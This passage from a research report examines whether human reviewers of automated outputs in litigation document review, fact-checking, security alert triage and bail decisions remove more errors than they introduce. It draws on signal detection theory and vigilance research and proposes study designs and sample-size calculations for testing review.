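A reviewer who records an answer before seeing the machine's makes one judgement that the machine couldn't influence. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but they didn't test it themselves. Shi and colleagues list it as a remedy to try in future experiments. Stewart and Kukucka propose a version for face matching, in which the software reveals its scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision, then records any change. They acknowledge that this may not prevent bias, but the record would show when a score changed an examiner's mind.

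This requires the reviewer to do the whole task, so the organisation loses the time that quick checking was supposed to save, but it learns where the reviewer and the software disagree. In the earlier example, where the software made 100 errors on 1,000 questions and the reviewer made 200, they disagreed on 260 questions and shared 20 errors. A second person who settled the disagreements would leave the 20 shared errors uncorrected, but the result would still have fewer errors than the software alone if that person was right on more than about 69% of the disagreements.

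#### Hiding confidence scores

Hiding a confidence score is easy, but there is little evidence that it helps. When Jain and colleagues showed raters a fact-checker's verdict with a confidence score, the raters did significantly worse than unaided raters on the items the fact-checker got wrong. Raters shown only the verdict also did worse on those items, but the drop wasn't quite significant. This doesn't establish that the score caused the harm, because the difference between the two displays may be due to chance.

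The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between experiments that displayed confidence and those that didn't, and the fingerprint scores had no detectable effect. Shi and colleagues hid Sonnet's confidence and shuffled its candidate answers, yet raters still did worse on questions Sonnet got wrong. In two sets of questions where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the correct one only 11% and 16% of the time. Raters couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so they may have found the rationale for it more persuasive or shared the misconception behind it.

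#### Routing by confidence

An organisation can also keep the machine's confident answers and have people decide the rest without seeing its verdict. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences. The automated fact-checker alone was 87.7% accurate, and the majority view of several human raters was 80.6% accurate. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least certain, the raters scored 71.3% and the fact-checker 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the raters decided those 280 sentences, and to 91.3% when they also had evidence.

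Those gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, since some of the raters with evidence had practised in earlier rounds, and routing to practised raters without evidence later reached 90.3% accuracy. Each decision also took several people, which few legal or security teams could staff.

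Routing gained little or nothing in the tests by Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, described earlier. In Shi and colleagues' study, the models' stated confidence was only a moderate guide to which answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini's about 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

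Even where routing worked, it left many errors unreviewed. About 125 of the fact-checker's roughly 236 errors were among the confident answers that nobody checked. A person checking its verdicts on the sentences that did reach people would come across an error about 40% of the time, compared with 12% for the whole set.

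## Vigilance when errors are rare

A person who checks only a machine's low-confidence outputs may find an error in four out of ten. If the same person checks every output and the machine is right 99% of the time, about one in a hundred will contain an error. Experiments on searching for rare objects suggest that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, though the evidence from security work is mixed.

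### Why a reviewer misses an error

A contract lawyer who approves a wrong relevance label at five in the afternoon, after seven hours of checking, may have become less attentive over the day (the vigilance decrement). But the lawyer might have made the same mistake at nine in the morning if almost every label that week had been right and they had stopped expecting errors (the prevalence effect). Or the lawyer may have had only thirty seconds for a ten-page document and never reached the paragraph that mattered. A break would help with tiredness but do little about the time limit.

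Research on vigilance goes back at least to Norman Mackworth's work in 1948. Kosovicheva (2022) notes that people who watch for events over a long period do worse when the events are less frequent, so the effects of tiredness and rarity are hard to separate. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the brief events in those experiments with medical screening, where the image stays until the expert moves on. Documents and alerts also stay on the screen, so a reviewer whose attention lapses briefly can look again.

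The time an analyst has for each alert can be calculated from the alert rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour, which allows five minutes each. At 40 an hour, an analyst has only a minute and a half for each.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones separately from their readiness to object. It assumes that each output arouses some level of suspicion, and that wrong outputs arouse more on average. The levels for wrong and correct outputs overlap, because some real citations look odd and some invented ones look ordinary. The reviewer objects whenever their suspicion exceeds a level called the decision threshold.

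A hit is an objection to a wrong output, and a false alarm is an objection to a correct one. If every objection leads to a change, and every change to a wrong output corrects it, the hit rate equals the error-catch rate and the false-alarm rate equals the false-override rate. Lowering the reviewer's threshold for objecting raises both rates.

Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d prime"), is how much more suspicious a reviewer is, on average, of wrong outputs than of correct ones, measured in standard deviations. The standard model assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups. A reviewer with a *d′* of 0 is guessing. *d′* was about 1.1 for the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial and about 1.6 for the reviewers in Project A, the litigation matter that Keeling and colleagues studied.

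The best threshold depends on how common errors are. Let *e* be the machine's error rate and *m* the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a false override. If the average correct output has a suspicion level of zero, the threshold that minimises the total cost is

threshold = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *e*) / (*m* × *e*)] / *d′*

A reviewer might have a *d′* of 2 and consider missing an error as bad as objecting to a correct output (*m* = 1). If half of the outputs are wrong, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1, halfway between the two averages. The reviewer then catches 84% of the errors and objects to 16% of the correct outputs. If 1% of the outputs are wrong, the best threshold rises to about 3.3, and the reviewer catches about 10% of the errors and objects to about 0.05% of the correct outputs.

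| Machine error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors per 1,000 after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 500 | 159 |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 100 | 70 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 10 | 9.5 |

When errors are rare, a reviewer can miss many of them because they have sensibly set a high threshold for flagging an output as wrong. In 1,000 outputs with a 1% error rate, a reviewer who kept the threshold that was best at a 50% error rate would catch eight of the ten errors but spoil about 157 correct outputs.

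At a 1% error rate, if a missed error is ten times as bad as a false override, the best threshold for overriding an output catches 44% of errors and wrongly overrides 1.6% of correct outputs. If a missed error is 99 times as bad, the threshold returns to 1 and the catch rate to 84%. A manager who wants reviewers to catch most errors must therefore accept many false overrides, unless the reviewers get better at telling errors from correct outputs.

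Better evidence can greatly increase the share of errors a reviewer catches. If 1% of outputs are wrong and misses and false alarms are equally bad, raising *d′* from 2 to 4 lifts an optimal reviewer's catch rate from about 10% to 80%, and the reviewer spoils fewer than one in a thousand correct outputs. A lawyer who judges citations by how they look might have a *d′* of about 2, and one who looks each of them up should have a *d′* above 4. Cutting the time per item lowers *d′* because the lawyer has to go back to judging by appearance.

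### Rare targets in visual search

Most evidence on rarity comes from people searching pictures without a machine's help, so it can show how rarity changes their detection but not whether they would improve on a machine. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), 12 people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the 1% rate, each person searched 2,000 displays, about 20 of which contained a tool.

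Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found much the same with 20 people and a similar task. Ten of them missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays had one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. As tools became rarer, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% of the displays without one. These figures imply a *d′* of about 3.7 at all three rates. The false-alarm rates come from only a handful of key presses, but they fit the theory's prediction that rarity makes people less willing to report a target but no worse at recognising one.

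However, some of the extra misses were not sensible. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best threshold for a *d′* of 3.7 at the lowest rate would have missed about 20% of the tools, rather than the observed 31%. Participants were also told that it was imperative not to miss any.

Haste may explain the rest. Fleck and Mitroff gave the other ten people a key that reversed their previous answer, and their miss rates fell to 4%, 10% and 10%. Apparently they had often noticed the tool just as they pressed the key for "absent". Responses took less than three seconds on average, so a lawyer who spends two minutes on a document is less likely to make that kind of slip.

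Rarity can affect slower, expert work too. HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in clinical practice but 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common among the cases they read. But Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier radiology study, from 2003, that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

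#### Rarity or boredom

Tiredness doesn't explain Fleck and Mitroff's results. Half of their participants started with the displays in which tools were common and half with the displays in which tools were rare, and the order made no systematic difference. The program also prompted everyone to take a break after every 200 displays.

Boredom is a more likely cause of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays online for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After one in four displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the statistical models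 included mind wandering, prevalence usually added little to the predictions. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the prevalence effect.

The evidence that mind wandering caused the misses is indirect, because the researchers asked about it but didn't control it. Participants received no feedback, but Fleck and Mitroff showed that people often know when they have just missed something. Participants who realised they had missed something might have been more likely to say that their mind had wandered.

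*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* also gives reason to doubt that boredom fully explains missed targets. Participants looked for two types of target and missed more of whichever type was rarer, even though the total number of targets stayed the same. A bored or tired person should miss more of both.

The difference can be very large when one type of target almost never appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see.

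### Rare attacks in emails and alerts

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested for the prevalence effect in security work. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. At 1%, each person saw only three attacks, so individual results are very imprecise. The study compared people at different attack rates and gave them no machine verdicts to review.

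Wei (2023) tried to reproduce the finding in a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, but failed. Wei used real emails and phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant differences between the groups in participants' sensitivity, threshold or miss rate. This makes Sawyer and Hancock's result less well supported than the picture-search results, which Dewis and colleagues reproduced in 2026, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent from email.

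#### The intrusion-alert experiment

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) varied the share of alarms that were false. Its 52 participants, recruited at a US university, played junior analysts and decided which login alarms to escalate. Each alarm flagged logins to one account from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. One group saw 25 real attacks and 25 false alarms, and the other saw seven real attacks and 43 false alarms (86%).

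The typical participant detected about 85% of the attacks in either group. The average detection rate was 78% in the group with 50% false alarms and 69% in the group with 86%, but the researchers found no significant difference. Each person in the 86% group saw only seven attacks, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in detection of several percentage points. Attacks also made up 14% of that group's alarms, which is far from rare by the standards of a security centre.

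Median precision fell from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second, mainly because the second group had more false alarms to escalate. The average scores imply that the second group escalated a slightly smaller share of its false alarms, 23% compared with 28% in the first. Participants in the second group also took about 40% longer overall, perhaps because they had seen too few attacks to learn what one looked like.

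The software alone would have escalated every alarm, so it would have been wrong on 25 of the 50 alarms in one group and 43 of the 50 in the other. The participants were wrong on about 12 in each group. Their review removed far more errors when the software was worse, but they also dismissed between a fifth and a third of the real attacks.

#### Document reviewers

The litigation studies allow only a rough comparison. In Project A, where most of the selected documents were relevant, reviewers kept 95% of the relevant documents and 55% of the irrelevant ones. In the Redgrave study, where about 9% of the queue was relevant, reviewers kept about two-thirds of the relevant documents and 11% of the irrelevant ones. Both sets of figures give a *d′* of about 1.6 or 1.7. The two groups may therefore have been about equally good at recognising relevance, with a much stricter threshold where relevant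 documents were rare.

The prevalence effect would produce that result, but the Redgrave case's narrower definition of relevance could have produced it too. The published counts don't separate a reviewer's first hour from their eighth, so they can't show a vigilance decrement. Measuring one would require giving reviewers similar documents in random order and comparing their accuracy at different times of day.

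### How a better machine changes the reviewer's task

A better machine leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct, and if they also catch a smaller share of those errors, the benefit of review shrinks much faster than the number of errors. In the worked example, when the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the net number of errors that review removes from 1,000 outputs falls from 30 to about 0.5. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation stops more of them.

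But the stricter threshold also prevents harm. If the reviewer in the example kept the threshold that was best at a 10% error rate after the machine had improved, they would catch between four and five of the ten remaining errors but wrongly override about 18 correct outputs, more than doubling the number of errors. Training reviewers to stay as suspicious as they were before the machine improved could therefore make the results worse, unless missed errors do much more damage than false overrides.

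Reviewers may not adjust in this way. Low prevalence usually reduces both hits and false alarms in visual search, but in some experiments people widen their idea of a target as targets become rare (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). Someone picking out blue dots, for example, may start to count purplish ones as blue. A lawyer who has found no real mistakes in fifty drafts might likewise start to "correct" sound but unusual wording, which would raise the false-override rate.

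The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. If a new model stops inventing cases but still misdescribes a few real ones, the reviewer's *d′* falls along with the error rate. With a *d′* of 1 and a 1% error rate, a reviewer using the best threshold for weighting misses and false alarms equally would catch almost no errors. A total error rate of 1% may also consist of ten types of error at 0.1% each, and Airport Scanner players missed most items that appeared about that rarely.

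### What might help

#### Seeded errors

An organisation can plant errors so that reviewers encounter them more often. Airport security does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have found one. It is used mainly for training and monitoring.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets improve detection of real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 extra displays improved detection in the original 250, whether the extra displays came in a block with a T in half of them or were scattered through the task with a T in all of them. The scattered version raised the overall share of displays with a target to 25%. In a later experiment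 with two targets, scattered extra displays raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

The benefit didn't extend to other kinds of target. When students looked for both Ts and Os but the planted targets were all of one type, they became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at the letters that resembled the frequently planted target and didn't inspect more of the display, which may explain the result. Planting invented citations in legal drafts might therefore help lawyers find other invented citations without making them more likely to notice a misdescribed case.

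Planting enough errors takes work. If ten of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a team must add 100 seeded errors to raise the error rate to 10%, and someone must remove any that reviewers miss before the outputs take effect. Seeding could also lead reviewers to override more correct outputs, which could outweigh the benefit. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the technique, which used bursts of frequent targets, improved detection but increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but a rise of half a percentage point would be hard to notice in a laboratory and would lead reviewers to override about five more of the 990 correct outputs.

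#### Second readers and slower work

Experiments on adding a second reader have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one in which having two people search reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. Two reviewers who each catch 10% of the errors would together catch only 19%, even if their mistakes were independent, and would cost twice as much as one.

Wolfe and his colleagues also tried making people wait before answering, without success. In other experiments that Becker and colleagues review, showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at didn't help, and neither did splitting the display in two. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target removed the prevalence effect entirely, but the effect returned when they then had to decide whether that item was a target. A legal team might still find this approach useful if a lawyer picked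 the five citations in a draft that looked most doubtful and read those cases, since reading them would provide new evidence for the final decision.

Organisations can also reward people more for finding rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at detecting rare targets, although prevalence still affected performance more than reward did. This works like increasing the penalty for a miss, so false overrides may also rise.

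#### Rotation and smaller queues

Rotating reviewers reduces tiredness, but a fresh reviewer faces the same 1% error rate. Scheduled breaks didn't prevent the prevalence effect in Fleck and Mitroff's study, and the remedies that Becker and colleagues review don't include rotation. Rotation may still help security analysts on long shifts, whose attention could decline whatever the error rate.

Sending reviewers only the doubtful items makes errors more common in their queue without planting any. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, half of the 100 errors were among the 500 outputs with the lowest confidence scores. If a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 checked all 10,000 with the best threshold for a 1% error rate, about 95 errors would remain. If the reviewer checked only those 500, of which 10% are wrong, about 85 errors would remain and the reviewer would do one-twentieth of the work.

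This calculation assumes that people judge doubtful outputs as well as the rest, which may overestimate them if the items that are hard for the machine are also hard for people. Raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment improved on the machine when they judged only its least certain items, but the experiment didn't test whether a higher error rate made them more alert. Shortening the queue at random would save time, but errors would be just as rare among the remaining items.

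## How to test whether review helps

An organisation can test on its own work whether review removes more errors than it adds. It needs to compare the error rate after review with the error rate the same outputs would have had under full automation. In the notation used earlier, the first minus the second is

(1 − *e*)*r* − *ec*

so a negative number means that review helps.

The results should also include the catch rate, *c*, and the false-override rate, *r*, because very different reviewers can leave the same total number of errors. If a machine gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, 100 errors remain whether the reviewer changes nothing or fixes 50 errors and introduces 50 new ones. The catch rate can also fall while the total barely changes, as happened when Shi and colleagues showed raters Sonnet's suggestions.

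### Scoring outputs before and after review

In the simplest design, which hardly disrupts the work, the organisation saves each machine output before the reviewer sees it and then saves the version the reviewer approves. Independent experts later judge both versions without knowing which is which. Because both versions concern the same case, a run of hard cases can't skew the comparison.

An output that the reviewer left alone is the same in both versions, so it can't affect the difference between them. If a reviewer changes 67 of 1,000 outputs, the experts can work out the net effect of review by judging those 67 pairs. To work out the catch rate, they must also look for errors among the other 933, or among a random sample of them.

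The saved output represents full automation only if the reviewer didn't influence it. In continuous active learning, each of the reviewer's decisions retrains the software, so the team would have to freeze the model or run a copy trained on other people's labels. Blinding can also fail with drafts, because a lawyer's edits may be easy to recognise. The team could check this by asking the experts to guess which version came from the machine.

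Experts' mistakes matter most when the software makes few errors. Suppose the software gets 1% of 10,000 outputs wrong and an expert judges 97% of outputs correctly. The expert will recognise 97 of the 100 real errors but will also mark 297 correct outputs as wrong. If those 394 outputs are all counted as errors, a reviewer who caught half of the real errors and changed nothing else would appear to have caught only 12%.

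A second expert who independently rechecked the disputed outputs would repeat only about nine of those 297 mistakes. The recheck should also include some outputs on which the first expert agreed with the machine, because rechecking only disagreements can only move the labels towards the machine's answers, as in the Redgrave comparison. Even careful labellers differ. Agreement among the three people who labelled each default-judgment case for Worledge and colleagues ranged from 85% on the date of the last payment to 100% on the sworn declaration.

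Adding a more senior reviewer may not do much to establish which decisions are correct. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes tests during an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company, which involved more than 300 million documents. Experienced barristers worked in pairs, and each also reviewed 10% of their partner's documents. Partners agreed on between 56% and 97% of the shared documents, depending on the category. In five of the reviews, solicitors who knew the case well also judged the shared documents, and they agreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers agreed with each other.

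The barristers' idea of relevance also drifted. In one four-person review, a barrister marked 97% of his 39th batch relevant, when one colleague's rate had fallen to 3% and another's to 15%. The fourth had already run out of relevant documents. Shared documents let the team spot this quickly but didn't stop it. A long study needs shared documents throughout, because reviewers who agree in the first week may no longer agree in the eighth.

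### Random audits and the elusion test

Scoring only reviewed outputs leaves out everything that no reviewer saw. A team can instead audit random samples of what reviewers accepted, what they rejected and what the software never selected. It can sample each group at a different rate, as long as it weights each sampled item by the number of items it represents. The invented example below covers 10,000 documents.

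| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Weight | Estimated relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected and accepted | 1,500 | 300 | 240 | 5 | 1,200 |
| Selected but rejected | 500 | 250 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Never selected | 8,000 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 400 |

About 1,700 documents are relevant. The software selected 1,300 of them, a recall of 76%, along with 700 irrelevant ones. Reviewers removed 400 of the 700 irrelevant documents, a catch rate of 57%, and wrongly removed 100 of the 1,300 relevant ones, a false-override rate of 8%. That left 1,200 relevant documents, a recall of 71%. Without the weights, recall after review would appear to be 77% (240 of 310).

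The last row is the least certain because each relevant document in the sample represents 20. With sampling error alone, the true number of relevant documents there could be anywhere from about 250 to 610, and recall after review could be anywhere from 63% to 78%. But the estimated loss of recall from review stays between five and seven percentage points across that range, so the audit is much better at comparing the two arrangements than at measuring either one.

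An elusion test, which audits only the last row, would estimate recall after review at 79% (1,500 of 1,900). That estimate leaves out the relevant documents that reviewers rejected and counts 300 irrelevant documents as successes because reviewers accepted them.

The people who judge the sample can distort the result further. Harbison and his co-authors note that each document these judges mark relevant lowers the recall their team can report, so the judges may apply a stricter standard than they did in the review itself. In six categories, the researchers compared elusion tests of a leading commercial tool with a fuller count that included relevant documents found by a rival system or mislabelled by reviewers. Recall averaged 70% in elusion tests that the original reviewers judged and 57% by the fuller count.

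Using different reviewers for the elusion test didn't solve the problem. Their tests gave an average recall of 69%, and individual results varied widely. In one further category, estimated recall was 89% in the original reviewers' test and 15% in the new reviewers' test. In another, where the definition of relevance was vague, reviewers could justify rejecting almost everything in the sample, and the two tests gave 98% and 100%. Two of the researchers developed the rival system, which did better than the commercial tool, but that wouldn't explain why two elusion tests of the same tool gave such different results.

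*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) argues that a recall estimate is valid only if the relevance judgments behind it are independent of the process being tested, and that recall is most useful for comparing methods. It presents two ways to build blinded judgments into the review, illustrated with litigation over an insurer's collapse. A team could apply the same principle by mixing a random sample of documents the software did not select into the reviewers' usual batches. Reviewers who can't tell which decisions will count against the software have no reason to judge those documents more strictly.

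### Randomising which cases people review

Some effects of review, such as the harm an attacker does while an alert waits for an analyst, appear only when an organisation acts on its decisions. To measure them, the organisation can act on the machine's output immediately in a random half of cases and have people review the other half first.

This design compares reviewed cases with different, unreviewed ones, so it needs more cases. If reviewers handle only half the usual number, they may check each one more carefully than they could in normal work, so the study should keep their time per case the same. Cases can also affect one another. One intrusion may set off twenty alerts, and an analyst who investigates a single reviewed alert would discover the attack behind the unreviewed ones. The team should therefore randomly assign whole incidents, with all their alerts.

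Where case-by-case assignment is impractical, teams can switch from one arrangement to the other on randomly chosen dates. Teams that have not yet switched are the comparison for those that have, so a software update that reaches every team at once biases the comparison little. But with only six teams, one unusual team can determine the result, no matter how many cases it handles.

### Comparing with the algorithm alone when outcomes are unseen

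*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compare judges with software even when a court won't let software decide alone and some outcomes can't be observed. If a judge demands cash bail, for example, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble without it. The method is to choose at random the cases in which judges see the software's recommendation.

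When a judge releases someone without bail, the court can see whether that person later misses a hearing or commits a crime, so researchers can count wrong releases among cases decided with and without recommendations. They can't count unnecessary bail directly, but random assignment means that both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If judges with recommendations release 20 more of those people, they must have demanded unnecessary bail from 20 fewer. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in unnecessary bail without knowing the total for either group.

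They can then score the software, because they can compute its recommendation in every case. When the software and the judge agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference between them. When the judge released someone and the software would have demanded bail, the court knows what the person did. The only unknown outcomes that matter are in cases where the judge demanded bail and the software would have released the person. The researchers calculate the difference twice, first assuming that all of those people would have offended and then that none would have. The true difference lies between the two results, apart from sampling error.

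The range is narrow only if such cases are uncommon. Each one is an error by either the judge or the software, so if they make up 7% of all cases, the range can be about 14 percentage points wide. Having two groups helps narrow the range, because judges who see a recommendation of release follow it more often, which reveals more outcomes.

#### The pretrial result

The researchers applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment software uses age and criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss a hearing, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a promise to return.

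Judges agreed with the software in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen its recommendation and in 76% when they had. The recommendations didn't significantly improve their decisions. Judges demanded bail about a quarter of the time with or without the recommendation, so seeing it changed which defendants they released but not how many.

The software alone would have demanded bail in 36% of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that it would have imposed significantly more unnecessary bail than judges did, whether or not they used it, and they found no clear difference in wrong releases. The software's overall error rate was also significantly higher when the outcome was new violent crime. For that outcome, judges working without the software were clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail did at least 35% as much harm as a wrong release. For missed hearings, they were clearly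 preferable only if unnecessary bail did at least 1.63 times as much harm as a wrong release. The open-weight language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts.

These results seem to contradict the bail study by Angelova and her co-authors, but that study compared judges and software at the same release rate. In Dane County, the software recommended bail more often than the judges did, and a more lenient cut-off might have reduced its disadvantage. The Dane County results are also interim, based on about 40% of the cases in the trial.

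The method assumes that a recommendation affects the defendant only through the judge's decision, and that one case doesn't influence the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible.

Security teams usually learn the truth only about alerts that somebody investigates, but they can estimate how many more attacks one group of analysts missed than another without finding any of the missed attacks. Suppose a team randomly splits 20,000 alerts between analysts who see the software's verdict and analysts who don't. The first group confirms 160 attacks and the second confirms 200. Each half of the alerts should contain about the same number of attacks, so the analysts who saw the verdicts probably missed about 40 more.

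### Planting errors

Threat image projection adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags, so an airport can measure how many threats its screeners catch without waiting for real ones.

A legal or security team can calculate a catch rate by planting wrong outputs in the same way, without asking experts to search thousands of outputs. Researchers have already done this with professionals by covertly adding reordered candidate lists to fingerprint examiners' casework. A fault can also supply real errors, as it did when the child-welfare tool showed wrong scores, but a team can't schedule a test around one.

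Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. The best source is probably the same software's past mistakes, but the organisation knows only about the mistakes somebody found, and those may be easier to catch than the rest. A random audit can show whether the planted errors are too easy. They are if, for example, reviewers catch 70% of them but only 40% of the natural errors that the audit uncovers.

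Planting errors also makes them more common, which may help reviewers catch them. To test for this, a team could plant few errors in some weeks and more in others. If the catch rate rises with the number planted, the rate in ordinary work is probably lower than in either set of weeks. The team should also compare how often reviewers override correct output in weeks with and without planted errors.

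A fake citation planted as a test could reach a judge if a lawyer misses it, and a simulated attack could lead an analyst to shut down a working server. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted errors and remove each one before it takes effect. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when. If managers use the results to discipline people, reviewers may spend their time looking for planted errors. A law firm shouldn't bill clients for time its lawyers spend on planted errors.

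### How many cases a study needs

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether a new display raises the catch rate from 50% to 60%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive in a two-sided test. The number of machine errors it needs in each arm is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)²

which comes to about 385, or nearly 390 with a slightly more exact formula. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the team plants no errors, each arm needs about 39,000 outputs. At 300 documents per reviewer per day, the rate given in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024), that is 130 days of one person's work per arm. The experts would then still have to find the errors.

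Planting one error in every 100 outputs saves experts from having to search for errors, but reviewers must still check 39,000 outputs to encounter 390 planted errors. Planting one in every ten would cut the total to 3,900 outputs, though the reviewers' task would then hardly resemble one in which errors are rare.

Testing whether review beats full automation can take far fewer outputs if experts compare the versions before and after review than if different outputs are randomly assigned to review or automation. In the report's first example, the machine was wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer corrected 40 errors and introduced 27 in every 1,000 outputs. Comparing versions would take about 3,000 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting that net benefit, and experts would have to score only the roughly 200 pairs in which the reviewer changed the output. Random assignment would take about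 7,900 outputs in each group for the same chance.

Both calculations treat every decision as independent, but decisions by the same reviewer tend to be alike. If 20 reviewers each meet about 20 errors and their results are only slightly clustered (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the test needs nearly twice as many errors. Having every reviewer work in both arms avoids much of this increase, because a careless reviewer then lowers both catch rates.

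The year-long study that Worledge and her co-authors at Stanford are planning could easily reach these numbers. They intend to measure how their default-judgment assistant affects a court's live work, including long-term and downstream effects. In their simulation, each case required seven decisions and the assistant got 7.5% of them wrong, so about 740 cases would contain 390 errors. If three people each spent 14 minutes labelling every case, as the research assistants did, the labelling would take about 520 hours in total. If the court also saves the assistant's recommendations before staff see them, the study could show whether staff improve on the assistant after months of use.

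### A protocol for litigation documents

In a hypothetical lawsuit, software has selected 60,000 of 300,000 documents as relevant. One party plans to have ten first-pass reviewers check the selection, which would take about four weeks at 300 documents a day each. The study mixes a random sample of 4,000 selected documents and 2,000 unselected ones into the reviewers' normal batches.

It compares three arrangements:

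- full automation, using the labels that the software saved before review;
- review in which the reviewer sees the software's label and its reasons;
- review in which the reviewer sees the passages the software relied on but not its label.

The party assigns batches to the two forms of review at random, and each reviewer does some of both. It evaluates full automation using only the saved labels, so every document still gets the usual checks before release. Each form of review covers 2,000 selected documents. If 22% of the selections are wrong, as in Project A, each form will cover 440 wrong selections, enough to tell a 50% catch rate from a 60% one. Reviewers also see unselected documents, so the party can measure whether they recover relevant ones. It can then ignore changes to unselected documents to see what ordinary one-sided review would have achieved.

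Two senior lawyers provide the reference standard. They work from the same written instructions as the reviewers and the software, see the 6,000 documents in random order and don't know what anyone else decided. A third lawyer settles their disagreements. The party reports the results with and without the disputed documents, because if the benefit of review disappears without them, it may only reflect a difference of interpretation.

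The experts would do about 43 days of work in total if they also read 300 documents a day and disagree on 15% of them. At an assumed $3,000 a day, that would cost about $130,000. First-pass review of the unselected documents would add about seven days. The whole study would take roughly two months. The Irish tests had a budget of about €3 million, but they covered ten categories and two systems over 20 months.

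Before anyone sees the results, the party should decide how many irrelevant documents it would hand over to avoid losing one relevant document. It should count privileged documents separately. Lawyers who consider human review indispensable would have good support if reviewers corrected more errors than they introduced and lowered recall by no more than, say, two percentage points. Privileged documents that only reviewers caught would also support their view. Advocates of automation would have the better case if reviewers introduced at least as many errors as they corrected.

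If the case for selective review is right, review should bring little or no benefit across the whole sample but a clear benefit where the software is least confident. To test this fairly, the party should choose the confidence cut-off using half the documents and measure the benefit on the other half. If reviewers who saw the passages without the label did better, that would support building the software for verification. People who think human review is owed regardless could keep that view whatever the results. But if reviewers catch almost none of the errors, the party can't claim that their review is meaningful oversight.

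### A protocol for alert triage

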